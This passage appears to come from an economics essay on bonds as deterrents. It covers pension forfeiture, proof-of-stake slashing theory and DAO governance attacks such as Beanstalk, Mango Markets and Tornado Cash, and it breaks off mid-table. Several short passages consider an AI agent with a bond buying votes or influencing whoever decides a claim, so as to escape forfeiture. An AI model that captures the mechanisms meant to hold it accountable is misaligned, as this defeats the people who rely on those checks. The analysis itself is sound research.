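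Without the number of officers at each career stage, these arrest counts can't show whether an officer becomes more likely to offend near retirement. Supervisors also have more opportunities to steal, and people who stay for 18 years differ from those who leave after five. By Becker and Stigler's reasoning, an officer just short of earning a pension should be especially careful if the force can actually take the pension away. Stinson and colleagues found that employers were less likely to dismiss, rather than suspend, experienced offenders, and that these officers resigned more often, although courts convicted them more often.

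A more direct test is to compare places where the state can and can't take the pension. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, did this across American states and found less misconduct where forfeiture laws were stronger. They call their evidence "admittedly casual", and the difference may arise because states with strict pension laws also train, supervise or report on their police differently.

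Studies of officials in mid-career support the basic mechanism better. Olken describes a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of the prices hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for identical supplies during a crackdown on corruption. Prices fell by about 15 percent at first, and were still about 10 percent below their original level after monitoring had eased. Pay mattered only in the later phase, when a purchasing officer whose pay was 10 percent higher relative to outside jobs paid about 2.5 percent less for supplies. One explanation is that intense monitoring deters theft by itself, but under lighter monitoring deterrence depends on how much the officer has to lose.

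The future income that restrains an official may come from corruption. Olken also describes a study by Niehaus and Sukhtankar of an Indian employment program in which officials put invented workers on the payroll. When stealing from projects that paid by the day became more profitable, officials stole less from projects that paid by the piece. They seem to have been protecting a job that had become more lucrative. This restraint disappears in the last period, when officials have no future opportunities to steal.

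Audits can also find problems without producing the proof needed to punish anyone. In an experiment in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit of village road projects from 4 percent to 100 percent. The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28 percent to 19 percent. The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of villages, but mostly irregular procedures and missing paperwork, which don't prove theft. If the state had needed proof to take an official's pension, it would have had little chance of taking one there, even though an audit was certain.

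### Employers who keep the bond

An employer who holds a worker's money can gain by accusing the worker falsely. This weakens deterrence as well as being unfair. Return to the official with the bribe of 20, and suppose that an honest official loses the pension with probability f, while a corrupt one still loses it with probability 0.25. Honesty now protects the pension only to the extent that the two probabilities differ, so the pension must be at least

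$$P = \frac{0.75\times 20}{0.25-f}.$$

The required pension is 75 at f = 0.05 and 150 at f = 0.15, and it grows without limit as f approaches 0.25. A larger pension also gives the employer more reason to make a false accusation.

The risk is greatest when the employer requires large bonds and monitors little. Audits cost money, so in theory the state could save by auditing rarely and charging a high entrance fee. If it caught only 1 percent of bribes, the official in the example would have to post 1,980, or about 40 years' pay. Olken notes that a fee of this size would encourage the state to dismiss people without cause.

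One proposed safeguard is to give forfeited bonds to a third party, so that the employer gains nothing by taking them. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, reply that the employer can still profit from the threat of forfeiture. If the bond would go to the Red Cross, the employer can offer not to forfeit it in return for longer hours or lower pay.

Reputation is a better safeguard, at least for employers who expect to keep hiring. A firm known for cheating would have to pay more to attract workers. Akerlof and Katz cite a study by Allen, Clark and Sumner in which 75 percent of pensioners received at least one pension increase between 1973 and 1979, many of them from firms that had no legal obligation to pay it. Dickens and colleagues also doubt that fear of dishonest employers is the main reason bonds are rare. If it were, large, well-established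 firms should be able to collect bonds more easily and pay lower wages, but they pay higher ones.

Dickens and colleagues give more weight to law and morale. American and English courts refuse to enforce contract terms they regard as penalties, meaning terms that charge far more than the harm done. A bond large enough to make up for a low chance of detection is usually a penalty in this sense. Courts don't treat dismissal as a penalty, even when the worker loses more in seniority pay than the employer lost through the misconduct. Dickens and colleagues add that managers hesitate to impose punishments that seem excessive, and that honest workers may resent having to post a bond.

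The law also limits what employers can do with pensions. Private employers in the United States have to vest a pension after a certain number of years, and the worker then keeps the right to it even if dismissed. Some states take a public employee's pension only after a criminal conviction and a hearing, and allow an appeal. These rules protect honest workers, but they also reduce the chance of collecting from dishonest ones. In the deterrence condition, vesting reduces B and requiring proof reduces c.

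Bankruptcy is harder to deal with, because a failing firm has a last-period problem of its own. If the official in the example thinks the pension has only an 80 percent chance of being paid, a promised 60 is worth 48, which is too little to deter the bribe. The promise would have to rise to 75 to be worth 60, but larger promises don't help an employer who is running out of money. Johnsen and Marcus point out that many state and city pension systems are badly underfunded. Setting money aside with an independent guarantor would help.

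### The payer has to survive

All the pension calculations assume that the employee's misconduct leaves the enforcer in place. Widespread corruption can weaken the enforcer even if the pension fund is intact. Olken gives an example in which the chance of detection equals the share of officials who are honest. If the bribe is worth 20 and an official has 60 to lose, he stays honest when more than a quarter of the others do. Once the honest share falls below a quarter, every official does better by accepting bribes, even with 60 at stake.

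A single act can disable the enforcer if it is large enough. Suppose a police chief joins a coup on the last day before retirement. If the coup fails, the old government can cancel the chief's pension. If it succeeds, the chief's allies control the pension board and can pay the full amount or double it. The pension deters an ordinary bribe on the last day because the government will still be in power to withhold it.

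## Can slashing punish validators who control the chain?

On a proof-of-stake blockchain, the validators who post bonds also vote on whether to take them. They have this power from the start, unlike a police chief who joins a coup and gains control of the pension board only if the coup succeeds.

Suppose Carol sells 100 coins to an exchange for dollars, then gets the blockchain's computers to accept a different payment history, in which she sent the same coins to herself. She now has both the coins and the dollars, a fraud called a double-spend. Under proof of stake, each validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake, the coins it has locked up. In one common design, a block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have signed it. Two conflicting blocks can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the stake sign both, because two groups of two-thirds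 overlap by at least a third. Anyone can check the contradictory signatures of each validator in the overlap.

Slashing uses those signatures as evidence. Ben Edgington's *Slashing*, on eth2book.info, explains that Ethereum penalizes an offender only after a validator puts the evidence into a block, for a small reward, and the network confirms that block. Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, a guide from a staking company, gives the amounts. An offender loses 1/4096 of its balance at once and must wait 36 days to leave. After 18 days it loses a further share of its balance, equal to three times the share of all stake that committed offenses in the surrounding 36 days. Each offender therefore loses 15 percent of its balance if 5 percent of the stake offends, and all of it if a third does.

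The penalty rises steeply with the share of stake involved because a lone offender has probably made a mistake, while validators with a third of the stake can break the chain. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes the full penalty as a credible threat against an attack by a third or more of the stake. The threat depends on someone getting evidence of the attack into an accepted block.

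### The case for slashing

Kannan and Deb set out the standard argument in a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* (2023). They imagine an outsider who bribes validators to double-sign. Suppose 300 validators have staked 100 each and would earn 5 for honest work, and the attack needs 100 of them. The outsider promises each participant 6 if the attack fails and 1 if it succeeds. To give a system without slashing its best chance, they assume that a successful attack on it makes the coin worthless.

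| What a validator ends up with | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No slashing, refuses the bribe | 105 | 0 |
| No slashing, accepts the bribe | 106 | 1 |
| Slashing, refuses the bribe | 105 | 100 |
| Slashing, accepts the bribe | 6 | 1 |

Without slashing, a validator gains 1 by accepting the bribe, whatever the others do. The attack destroys 30,000 of stake but costs the outsider only 100 in bribes, because a validator who refuses loses just as much from the fall in the coin's price. With slashing, the outsider has to offer each validator more than the stake it would lose, which raises the total to at least 100 × 100 = 10,000, a third of all the stake.

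The half of the table with slashing also leaves out the fall in the coin's price, though. *The case against slashing?*, a 2024 blog post on cryptologie.net, questions this omission. If the coin still became worthless, a validator who refused the bribe would end up with 0 instead of 100 after a successful attack. The bribe of 1 would then be enough again for anyone who expected the attack to succeed, and slashing would deter only validators who thought it might fail.

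Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, turn the argument into a general test, under which a chain is safe if an attack costs more than it can bring in. In June 2023, Ethereum carried about $410 billion of assets and had about $33 billion staked, so slashing a third of the stake would have cost attackers about $11 billion. That is far less than $410 billion, but attackers can't simply take those assets. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* explains that they can't create new coins or empty other people's accounts, because the other computers on the network also check every transaction. Attackers profit mainly by reversing payments after someone has handed over something outside the chain in return, such as the exchange's dollars. Deb and colleagues therefore advise exchanges to wait before paying out, long enough for users to recognize that any rival history appeared later.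 They also propose using the slashed stake to compensate victims who have bought insurance.

Waiting reduces G, the gain from the breach, and slashing is meant to supply B, the bond. Both calculations set c, the collection probability, to 1. Kannan and Deb assume that someone can submit the evidence to a version of the chain that everyone else keeps using, and that this version then slashes the stake.

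### When can a chain punish only the attackers?

In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) asked when any protocol could guarantee such a punishment. They define an attack as making honest participants accept conflicting histories, and call it cheap if the attackers lose nothing afterwards. If the attackers lose only because the coin or the mining hardware loses value for everyone, the attack is "expensive due to collapse". They want a protocol in which every attack is "expensive in the absence of collapse" (EAAC).

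To define this, they hold market prices fixed and compare what each group has invested, I, with what it can still recover, V. A protocol is EAAC if

$$V_{\text{honest}} \ge I_{\text{honest}} \text{ always}, \qquad V_{\text{attackers}} < I_{\text{attackers}} \text{ at some time after an attack.}$$

Suppose attackers have staked 40 coins and honest validators 60. The attack is expensive in the required sense if the chain confiscates 33 of the attackers' coins and none of the honest validators', but cheap if the attackers have already withdrawn their 40. The definition leaves out what the attackers gain from the double-spend, so even an EAAC protocol may be worth attacking if that gain is large enough.

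If a protocol has to keep working while honest participants come and go, it can't be EAAC against attackers with half the resources. Suppose groups X and Y each hold half. A group that hears nothing from the other has to carry on alone, since the others may be offline. If X is malicious, it can ignore Y, build its own history in private and publish it later. Anyone who joins after that sees two complete histories with equal resources behind them. They would see the same thing if X were honest and Y had built its history in private, so a rule that punished X in the first case would also punish it in the second.

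The result covers both Bitcoin and proof-of-stake chains that follow Bitcoin's rule of accepting the longest history. Adding stake to such a chain therefore doesn't make slashing reliable. Budish and colleagues see this as a justification for Ethereum's inactivity leak, which drains the stake of validators who appear to be offline. The possibility of slashing depends on honest validators staying online, and the leak gives them a reason to do so.

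If honest validators are always online but messages can take any length of time to arrive, a third of the stake is enough to attack and escape punishment. Suppose X, Y and Z each hold a third, only Y is malicious, and messages between X and Z are delayed. Y behaves towards X as if it had heard nothing from Z, and towards Z as if it had heard nothing from X. The protocol has to keep going when a third of the stake falls silent, so X and Z each confirm a separate history of transactions with Y's help. Both histories can include Y's withdrawal. By the time X and Z hear from each other, Y has cashed out, so even a collapse in the coin's price no longer hurts it.

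A protocol can raise this limit by stopping more readily. If it has to keep running only when up to a fifth of the stake misbehaves, the theorem's limit rises from one-third to 1 − 2 × 1/5 = 3/5. But a group with just over a fifth of the stake may then be able to halt the chain.

### Why withdrawals have to be slow

Y escapes punishment because the evidence against it, though perfect, arrives after Y has withdrawn its bond. Budish and colleagues show that either confirming a transaction or withdrawing a stake must take time proportional to the longest possible message delay. Users want payments to go through in seconds or minutes, so withdrawals have to be slow. If honest validators might need a week to reach each other in an emergency, a one-day withdrawal period is too short, however large the stake.

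A slow withdrawal keeps a validator's stake at risk only until it ends. Deb and colleagues consider validators who once held two-thirds of the stake and have since left. They could still use their old keys to sign a rival history that branches off from an old block, and they would have nothing left to lose. Since nobody can punish them at that point, Ethereum and similar chains make the rival history useless by having users' software reject histories that branch off too far back.

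### Attackers with less than two-thirds

Slashing can work if message delays have a known limit and honest validators stay online. Budish and colleagues designed a proof-of-stake protocol that is EAAC as long as attackers hold less than two-thirds of the stake. In normal operation, the protocol runs as fast as the network allows, perhaps in seconds. After an attack, it allows a much longer delay, perhaps days or weeks, for honest validators to find each other by any available means.

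The proof assumes that attackers hold less than two-thirds of the stake. They can't make a block final alone, so some honest validators must sign every final block, and conflicting blocks always leave evidence against at least a third of the stake. Validators vote in three stages instead of the usual two, so all honest validators receive this evidence soon after the attack. The protocol also locks stake long enough for the evidence to arrive before the attackers can withdraw.

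The honest validators then have to agree on a new starting block for the chain that removes the guilty validators' stake. They run a separate agreement procedure, with long pauses between rounds so that all the honest validators' messages arrive in time. A leader proposes a block, and if the proposal fails, another leader tries. Once they agree, the honest validators can approve the block by majority, because they hold most of the stake that remains after slashing.

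Only a third of the stake has to double-sign for an attack to succeed, so attackers who hold more can avoid double-signing with the rest of their coins. The table is based on that guaranteed loss of one-third of all stake.

| Attackers' share of stake | Part of their own stake they lose | Their share of what remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 83% | 10% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 60% | 56% | 40% |
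| 65% | 51% | 47.5% |

An attacker with 60 percent of the stake still holds 40 percent of the remaining stake after the first punishment, which is enough to attack again. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, show how to limit repeat attacks. If message delays stay within the known limit around the time of an attack, their recovery procedure ensures that attackers with less than five-ninths of the stake succeed at most once, and those with less than two-thirds at most twice. They also point out that proofs of guilt don't by themselves produce agreement on whom to remove, because honest validators may hold different proofs. Reaching agreement requires a procedure that the attackers can't obstruct.

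The guarantee ends once attackers control two-thirds of the stake, at least for a chain that has to keep running when almost a third of its validators fail. The attackers can then finalize blocks without honest validators, and after losing a third of the total stake they would still hold half of what remained. Like the protocol, Ethereum has slow withdrawals and slashes validators for double-signing, but it doesn't use the three-stage vote, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

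### An attack for any gain, however small

The results so far assume that a group of attackers already exists. But a validator who would like to attack doesn't know whether enough others would join, and the usual argument for slashing relies on this uncertainty. Without slashing, a validator could sign two conflicting blocks to see who followed, and lose nothing if nobody did. Slashing makes it risky to go first, because the two signatures give everyone the evidence to convict the validator.

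Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, reply that validators can learn whether others are willing to break a rule before anyone does. They define the monopoly threshold as the smallest share of voting power with which a coalition can both finalize conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter them. In their model, a slashing penalty is a transaction that takes effect only in a finalized block. A coalition above the threshold can therefore keep its own punishment out of the blocks until its members have withdrawn.

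Each validator is either honest, and follows the rules regardless, or rational, and maximizes its own payoff. For a rational validator i with stake sᵢ, the payoff is

$$u_i = \varepsilon \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{attack succeeds}\} - s_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{slashed or unable to withdraw}\},$$

where each **1** equals 1 if the event in braces happens and 0 otherwise, and ε is the gain from a successful attack. The theorem says that, whatever the mix of honest and rational validators turns out to be, it is an equilibrium for all rational validators to be ready to attack and to do so only if together they reach the threshold. Each gets ε if the rational validators reach the threshold, and 0 if they don't.

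The proof has two cases. Below the threshold, nobody double-signs, so there is nothing to slash, and no validator can bring about the attack alone. Above the threshold, the attack succeeds and the coalition blocks every penalty, so each member gets ε, the highest payoff possible in the model. A validator who stayed honest while the others attacked would get 0, so joining is strictly better.

The stake sᵢ drops out because it is multiplied by zero in both cases, so even a validator with 1 million at stake would join for a gain of 1. In the deterrence condition, c is high only while the gain is zero, and it is zero once there is something to gain. Raising the bond does not change this. Chung and Liu-Zhang extend the result, under further conditions, to chains that reward informers and to chains that also try to punish the planning.

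Leaving evidence of double-signing off the chain is harder to punish than double-signing itself, because the offense consists of something missing. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when validators fail to confirm transactions on time. It proves that a standard protocol can identify the culprits only if attackers control less than half of the validators and the network is unreliable less than half the time. Its method lets validators blame each other for a lack of progress and acts on patterns of majority blame. If most validators are honest, attackers can't frame an honest one while messages are arriving on time, but an attacking majority removes that protection. Double-signing can leave proof however many attackers there are, but a coalition with two-thirds of the stake can keep that proof off the chain, and nobody can prove that it did.

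### How much the theorem assumes

Chung and Liu-Zhang note that the coalition must be large, with more power than it would need just to break the chain's consistency. They don't calculate the threshold for a particular chain, but where blocks need two-thirds of the votes, a coalition with two-thirds can certainly finalize any block it likes. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee that Budish and colleagues proved for coalitions below two-thirds. The theorem also doesn't predict an attack. Honest behavior is an equilibrium too, because a validator who expects the others to stay honest can't gain by planning an attack, unless it already holds enough votes by itself. This equilibrium is fragile, because validators in the model lose nothing by being ready to attack.

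The model also assumes that everything happens on time. If the plan fails with probability η and failure costs the whole stake, Chung and Liu-Zhang's calculation guarantees that joining pays when

$$\varepsilon > \eta\,(\varepsilon + s_i).$$

With a stake of 100, a 1 percent chance of failure raises the gain needed to break even to about 1.01, a 5 percent chance to 5.26, and a 20 percent chance to 25. The size of the stake matters again once failure is a real possibility, and a conspiracy among thousands of strangers could fail in many ways.

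Withdrawal is the weakest part of the plan. In the model, voting power stays fixed until a set date, when all members leave together with their full stake. But Ethereum limits how much stake can leave at once, to about 57,600 ether a day since the Pectra upgrade, according to the wallet company Zelcore. Chorus One's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade* counts 1,069,029 active validators, which at 32 ether each comes to about 34.2 million ether. Two-thirds of that would take about 396 days to leave, even if nobody else were in the queue. The coalition would have to stay together and keep suppressing the evidence for more than a year.

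A withdrawal queue also divides the coalition. Suppose the coalition holds 80 coins, honest validators hold 20, and nobody adds new stake. Once 40 of the coalition's coins have been withdrawn, its remaining 40 are exactly two-thirds of the total, and after the next withdrawal the remaining members can no longer finalize blocks alone. They could still refuse to vote for blocks that contain the evidence, but this might stall the chain and block their own withdrawals. Every member would therefore want to leave early, and anyone who expected to be at the back of the queue would have good reason not to join the coalition.

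Chung and Liu-Zhang also leave out the fall in the coin's price and any response from users outside the voting process. A price fall could make the attack a loss for the coalition as a whole. But it does less to stop a small validator from joining, because the harm falls on everyone whether or not they took part, as *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails* (Leshno, Pass and Shi, 2024) observes about Bitcoin miners.

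### What slashing still achieves

Slashing is still useful against validators who can't control what goes into the blocks. A single validator who double-signs can't stop the others from including the evidence. A group with between one-third and two-thirds of the stake may break the chain's consistency, but it can lose a third of all the stake for doing so if withdrawals are slow enough and honest validators can coordinate. A coalition that overestimates its strength loses its bonds, so coalitions have a reason not to attack unless they are nearly certain to succeed.

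So far slashing has mostly caught careless operators. According to eth2book.info, all Ethereum slashings up to its latest revision seem to have come from operators who ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime, except for one attack on a relay that passes blocks to validators. Blockworks, citing the research firm Consensys, reports that fewer than 0.04 percent of active Ethereum validators have ever been slashed. These findings could mean that slashing deters attackers, or that nobody has assembled a large enough coalition to try.

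Slashing is strongest when the offenders don't vote on the penalty. Kannan and Deb give the example of EigenLayer, a system in which Ethereum validators pledge their stake a second time to guarantee some smaller service. If the service's validators cheat in a way that anyone can prove, Ethereum can take their stake, even if a single validator runs the whole service. Ethereum is an outside enforcer for the service, as a court is for a contractor. An AI agent with a bond in an Ethereum contract is in a similar position. To block a properly decided claim, it would have to win over validators with millions of ether. Influencing whoever decides the claim may be much easier.

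## How have attackers taken over the votes and oracles that judge them?

Many smart contracts leave the final decision to a vote. In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, people who hold a certain token vote on proposals, usually with one vote per token. Software then carries out the proposals that pass. A proposal can pay a supplier, rewrite the DAO's rules or empty its treasury. If the DAO holds an agent's bond, a vote can decide whether the agent loses it.

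Votes also settle questions of fact. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, relies on an oracle called UMA to report the winning side to its contracts. According to CoinDesk (2025), anyone can propose an answer by posting a $750 bond, and others can challenge it. After a challenge, holders of the UMA token vote, and Polymarket's contracts pay the side that the vote favors. Anyone can buy these tokens, including people who have bet on the outcome.

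### The price of a verdict

A vote is usually considered safe if capturing it costs more than the verdict is worth, the same test Deb and colleagues apply to whole blockchains. A DAO rarely confiscates tokens over how someone voted, so the cost is mainly the price of the votes.

Suppose a DAO has a treasury of 10 million and has issued 1 million tokens, which trade at 21 each. Half the tokens would cost 10.5 million, more than the treasury holds. But if holders of only 200,000 tokens usually vote, an attacker can win with just over 200,000, for about 4.2 million (ignoring the rise in price that such buying would cause). If the tokens keep some value after the theft, the attacker can also resell them.

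| How the attacker gets the votes | Net cost | Profit from taking the treasury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys half of all tokens, which become worthless | 10,500,000 | −500,000 |
| Buys 200,000 tokens, which become worthless | 4,200,000 | 5,800,000 |
| Buys 200,000 tokens and resells them at half price | 2,100,000 | 7,900,000 |
| Borrows 200,000 tokens for a day at 0.1 percent | 4,200 | 9,995,800 |

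When an attacker buys voting tokens, the tokens act as an informal bond, and the fall in their price after the attack acts as forfeiture. An attacker who borrows the tokens can vote without posting this bond, because the loan requires returning the same number of tokens whatever their price. The lender bears the fall in price, and the attacker pays only the fee. An ordinary lender would at least ask for collateral, but a flash loan needs none because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays within it. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes how attackers have used flash loans to pass proposals that pay the attackers.

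*SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024), a survey, points out that takeovers are especially attractive when a DAO's treasury is large compared with the value of its voting tokens. Token holders can remove this incentive by dissolving the DAO. DigixDAO's holders dissolved it and shared out the treasury when the treasury was worth more than all the tokens.

An attacker can also bribe existing token holders. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) argues that spreading tokens among more people can make bribery cheaper, although the briber then has to reach more holders. A small payment may be enough for someone with one token in a million, as it may be for a small validator.

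The same condition applies when a named evaluator decides instead of a vote, as in the escrow contracts that AI agents use to hire each other. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) considers an evaluator who is chosen by one of the parties and has posted no bond. This evaluator loses only future business by giving a false verdict, so a bribe of that value is enough. If the evaluator's identity is newly created, that value is close to zero, however much money the escrow holds.

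The paper's alternative is a committee drawn at random from people who have posted bonds. Let g be the attacker's gain from a false approval, t the number of approvals needed, and q the probability that a corrupt member loses its bond b. The attack loses money on average if

$$b > \frac{g}{t\,q}.$$

With a gain of 100,000, five approvals and a probability of 0.8, each bond must exceed 25,000. The proof assumes that the attacking group permanently loses the money paid in penalties. That may not happen if the corrupt members vote on their own penalties, as the judges do in Ruan and Zhang's design.

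### Seizing the judge

On April 17, 2022, an attacker took over Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Beanstalk counted votes from tokens held for only an instant, so a flash loan of about $1 billion gave the attacker a two-thirds majority and control of the money Beanstalk held, according to *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*.

Morris (2022) reports in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* that Beanstalk offered a bounty if the attacker returned 90 percent. But Chain Bulletin's *Beanstalk Farms Loses $182M Following Exploit* reports that the attacker took about $80 million and laundered it. The money doesn't seem to have been recovered. Omniscia, which had audited Beanstalk, blamed a flaw in the voting rules and said that the code in use differed from the code it had checked. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*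 reports that the developers disputed this account.

The exploit of Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by a DAO, gave the attacker votes on his own penalty. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of the platform's token and borrowed about $110 million of other people's assets against the inflated value. He then proposed a settlement and voted for it with 33 million stolen tokens, according to The Block's *Mango Markets community set to approve $47 million deal with hacker*. The other holders still outvoted him, Insurance Journal (2022) reports.

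Mango's team then offered its own terms, under which Eisenberg would keep nearly $50 million and return the rest, and the token holders would give up their claims and not pursue a criminal investigation. The proposal passed. McMillan, a Canadian law firm, writes that Eisenberg also voted for this proposal with tokens from the exploit, and then returned $67 million. The Block found no votes from the main wallets linked to the attack, so it is unclear whether the stolen tokens counted towards the result. Either way, the other holders had a strong reason to accept, because he still had most of their money.

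The token holders could give up their own claims but couldn't stop public prosecutors from bringing charges. Bloomberg's *Mango Markets DAO Members Vote in Favor of SEC Settlement* (2024) notes that Eisenberg was convicted of fraud in April 2024. In May 2025, the judge threw out the convictions, two because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district and the third, for wire fraud, because the judge found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made a false statement to the platform. A court that an attacker doesn't control can therefore still fail to punish the attacker. Fraud law usually requires a lie, and an attacker may not need to lie to software that accepts any valid transaction.

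### Changing the rules

Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of coins and was then under US sanctions, lost control of its voting system in May 2023. Its token holders approved a proposal containing a component that the proposal's author could replace. After the vote, the author replaced it, and the system ran code the voters had not approved. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* calls this "a bait and switch".

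The attacker used this to create more than 1 million fake votes and took more than $1 million over the following week, according to Fortune's *Hacker drained 1 million dollars from Tornado Cash governance system* (2023). Then, for reasons nobody has established, the attacker proposed returning control to the token holders. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the proposal passed on May 26 by 517,000 votes to none. With more than 1 million votes, the attacker could have defeated it alone, so the token holders regained control only because the attacker agreed.

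In 2026, two attackers changed the rules after winning a vote. In June, an attacker acquired more than half the votes in a small project called Token of Power and passed a proposal that created 10 billion new tokens, when only 16,384 existed. The attacker swapped them for other people's coins and made $1.58 million, according to BeInCrypto's *$1.58 Million Vanishes in Minutes*. In October, a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance's DAO, and about $1 million of collateral was moved out. The attacker later created 25 million voting tokens, according to a blockchain researcher cited in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*. Once an attacker can create votes at will, the remaining holders can't win back control by buying more tokens.

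### Buying the judge

In the largest of these thefts in 2026, on July 6, an attacker bought enough BONK, a token that began as a joke, to pass a proposal that emptied BonkDAO's treasury. QuillAudits, a security firm, estimates that the votes cost $4.4 million and the treasury held $21.2 million, so the attacker would have come out $16.8 million ahead even if the purchased tokens had become worthless. The attack needed neither loans nor rewritten code, and QuillAudits notes that every check in the DAO's program worked correctly. Exchanges paused withdrawals as a precaution, and the stolen tokens were still in the attacker's wallet when the firm published its analysis. According to The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal*, BonkDAO said it had traced the purchases to particular exchange wallets. That may help a court find the buyer, because large exchanges usually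 check their customers' identities.

Votes can be far cheaper than that. At the lending platform Term Finance, the votes needed to control its investment vaults cost about $951, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026). Faridi (2026), in *Ethereum Based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback*, dates the theft to August 23 and puts the loss at around $8.5 million, nearly 9,000 times the cost of the votes. Term then revoked the powers the votes carried, which protected the remaining money but didn't recover the stolen funds.

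On September 22, an attacker took control of two applications on Neutron, a blockchain that had entered a maintenance phase in June. Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that the attacker spent $20,199 on votes and took assets worth about $9.5 million. Neutron's operators paused it, and validators stopped Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, for about 24 hours. The attacker got away with only about 20 percent of the money.

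The validators also moved coins from the attacker's wallet to one controlled by several of their own companies. White gives the amount as 1.73 million coins in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, while Toon mentions 1.2 million. The rescue interrupted every other Cosmos Hub user for a day and required validators willing to take coins from a wallet without its owner's consent.

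Neutron's decline probably made the attack easier. A vote is worth little in a project with no future, but the project's contracts may still hold users' deposits. The enforcer therefore has a last-period problem, in which corrupting it becomes cheaper as its end approaches, even if the value under its control stays the same.

### A disputed verdict

In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. Between March 24 and 25, the market's estimated probability of a deal jumped from 9 to 100 percent, although neither government had announced an agreement. UMA's voters settled the question as "yes". ForkLog reports that one large holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25 percent of all votes.

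Whether this was an attack remains in dispute. A holder with a quarter of the votes has a lot of influence but not a majority, so others must have voted the same way. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* also found that nobody seemed to have made the large profit one would expect if someone had paid to corrupt the result. The result may have been a bad decision by voters who read the question differently. Polymarket acknowledged that it went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. The losing bettors could not appeal to another judge within the system.

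Much larger sums now depend on the same kind of decision. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation.

### Who could still act?

The money was easiest to recover when someone outside the captured vote controlled the way out:

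| Case | How the attacker influenced the verdict | Who could still act | What came back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | Seized the vote with a loan | Nobody in time | Apparently nothing |
| Mango Markets, October 2022 | Voted on his own penalty with stolen tokens | Other token holders and prosecutors | $67 million of about $110 million |
| Tornado Cash, May 2023 | Changed the rules after a vote | Only the attacker | Control, but apparently not the money |
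| UMA, March 2025 | Cast a large block of votes (disputed) | Polymarket, which refused refunds | Nothing |
| BonkDAO, July 2026 | Bought the vote | Exchanges, and possibly courts | Unsettled in July |
| Neutron, September 2026 | Bought the vote | Validators on two blockchains | About 80 percent kept from the attacker |

Users can also abandon a captured blockchain for a fork, as many Steem users did when they moved to Hive in 2020. This is easier when the asset at stake exists only on the blockchain, and harder once an attacker has exchanged it for something else.

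As far as anyone has established, the attackers in these cases were people. Eisenberg stood trial, but most of the others never identified themselves. The Neutron proposal was titled "AI Agent Takeover", but neither Toon nor White reports any sign that an AI was behind it. So these cases provide no evidence about whether an AI agent would try to take over a vote or could plan such an attack without help.

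These attacks are evidence about the institutions that an agent with a bond would face, because a vote that can hand over a treasury can also release a bond. The contracts count tokens without checking who or what holds them, so an agent with a wallet and $951 could have bought the same votes at Term Finance. Most of the attackers were stealing from a treasury and had posted no bond, so the thefts weren't disabling defections in the strict sense. Mango comes closest, since Eisenberg voted on the consequences of his own conduct. It is harder to estimate how often bonds would be released this way, because successful thefts attract far more attention than failed attempts or DAOs that nobody attacks.

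### Delays, vetoes and caps

The simplest defense is a waiting period between a vote and its execution. Neither Token of Power nor BonkDAO had one, and Token of Power's attacker proposed, approved and carried out the change in a single transaction. In *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, Faridi (2026) reports that in August 2026 the exchange Binance spotted a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million, less than 48 hours before it could take effect. Months before the theft from BonkDAO, holders in another project, Reserve, voted down a nearly identical proposal within 24 hours, according to *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) by Hypernative, a security firm that has Reserve as a customer.

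A delay helps only if someone is watching and can still stop the proposal. It also slows honest decisions, including urgent repairs, so some projects keep a faster route for emergencies. The Neutron attacker used one, adding the purchased votes 12 minutes before an expedited vote closed, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage* (2026).

Votes that arrive late can defeat a long voting period as well. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examines an attack on Compound, a lending platform, in July 2024. The group behind it had bought tokens through 29 wallets over four months and borrowed another 118,089. Opponents suspected that it held about 325,000 tokens, when it really had more than 680,000. It cast most of its votes in the last 34 minutes:

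| Votes on the Compound proposal | Number |
| --- | --- |
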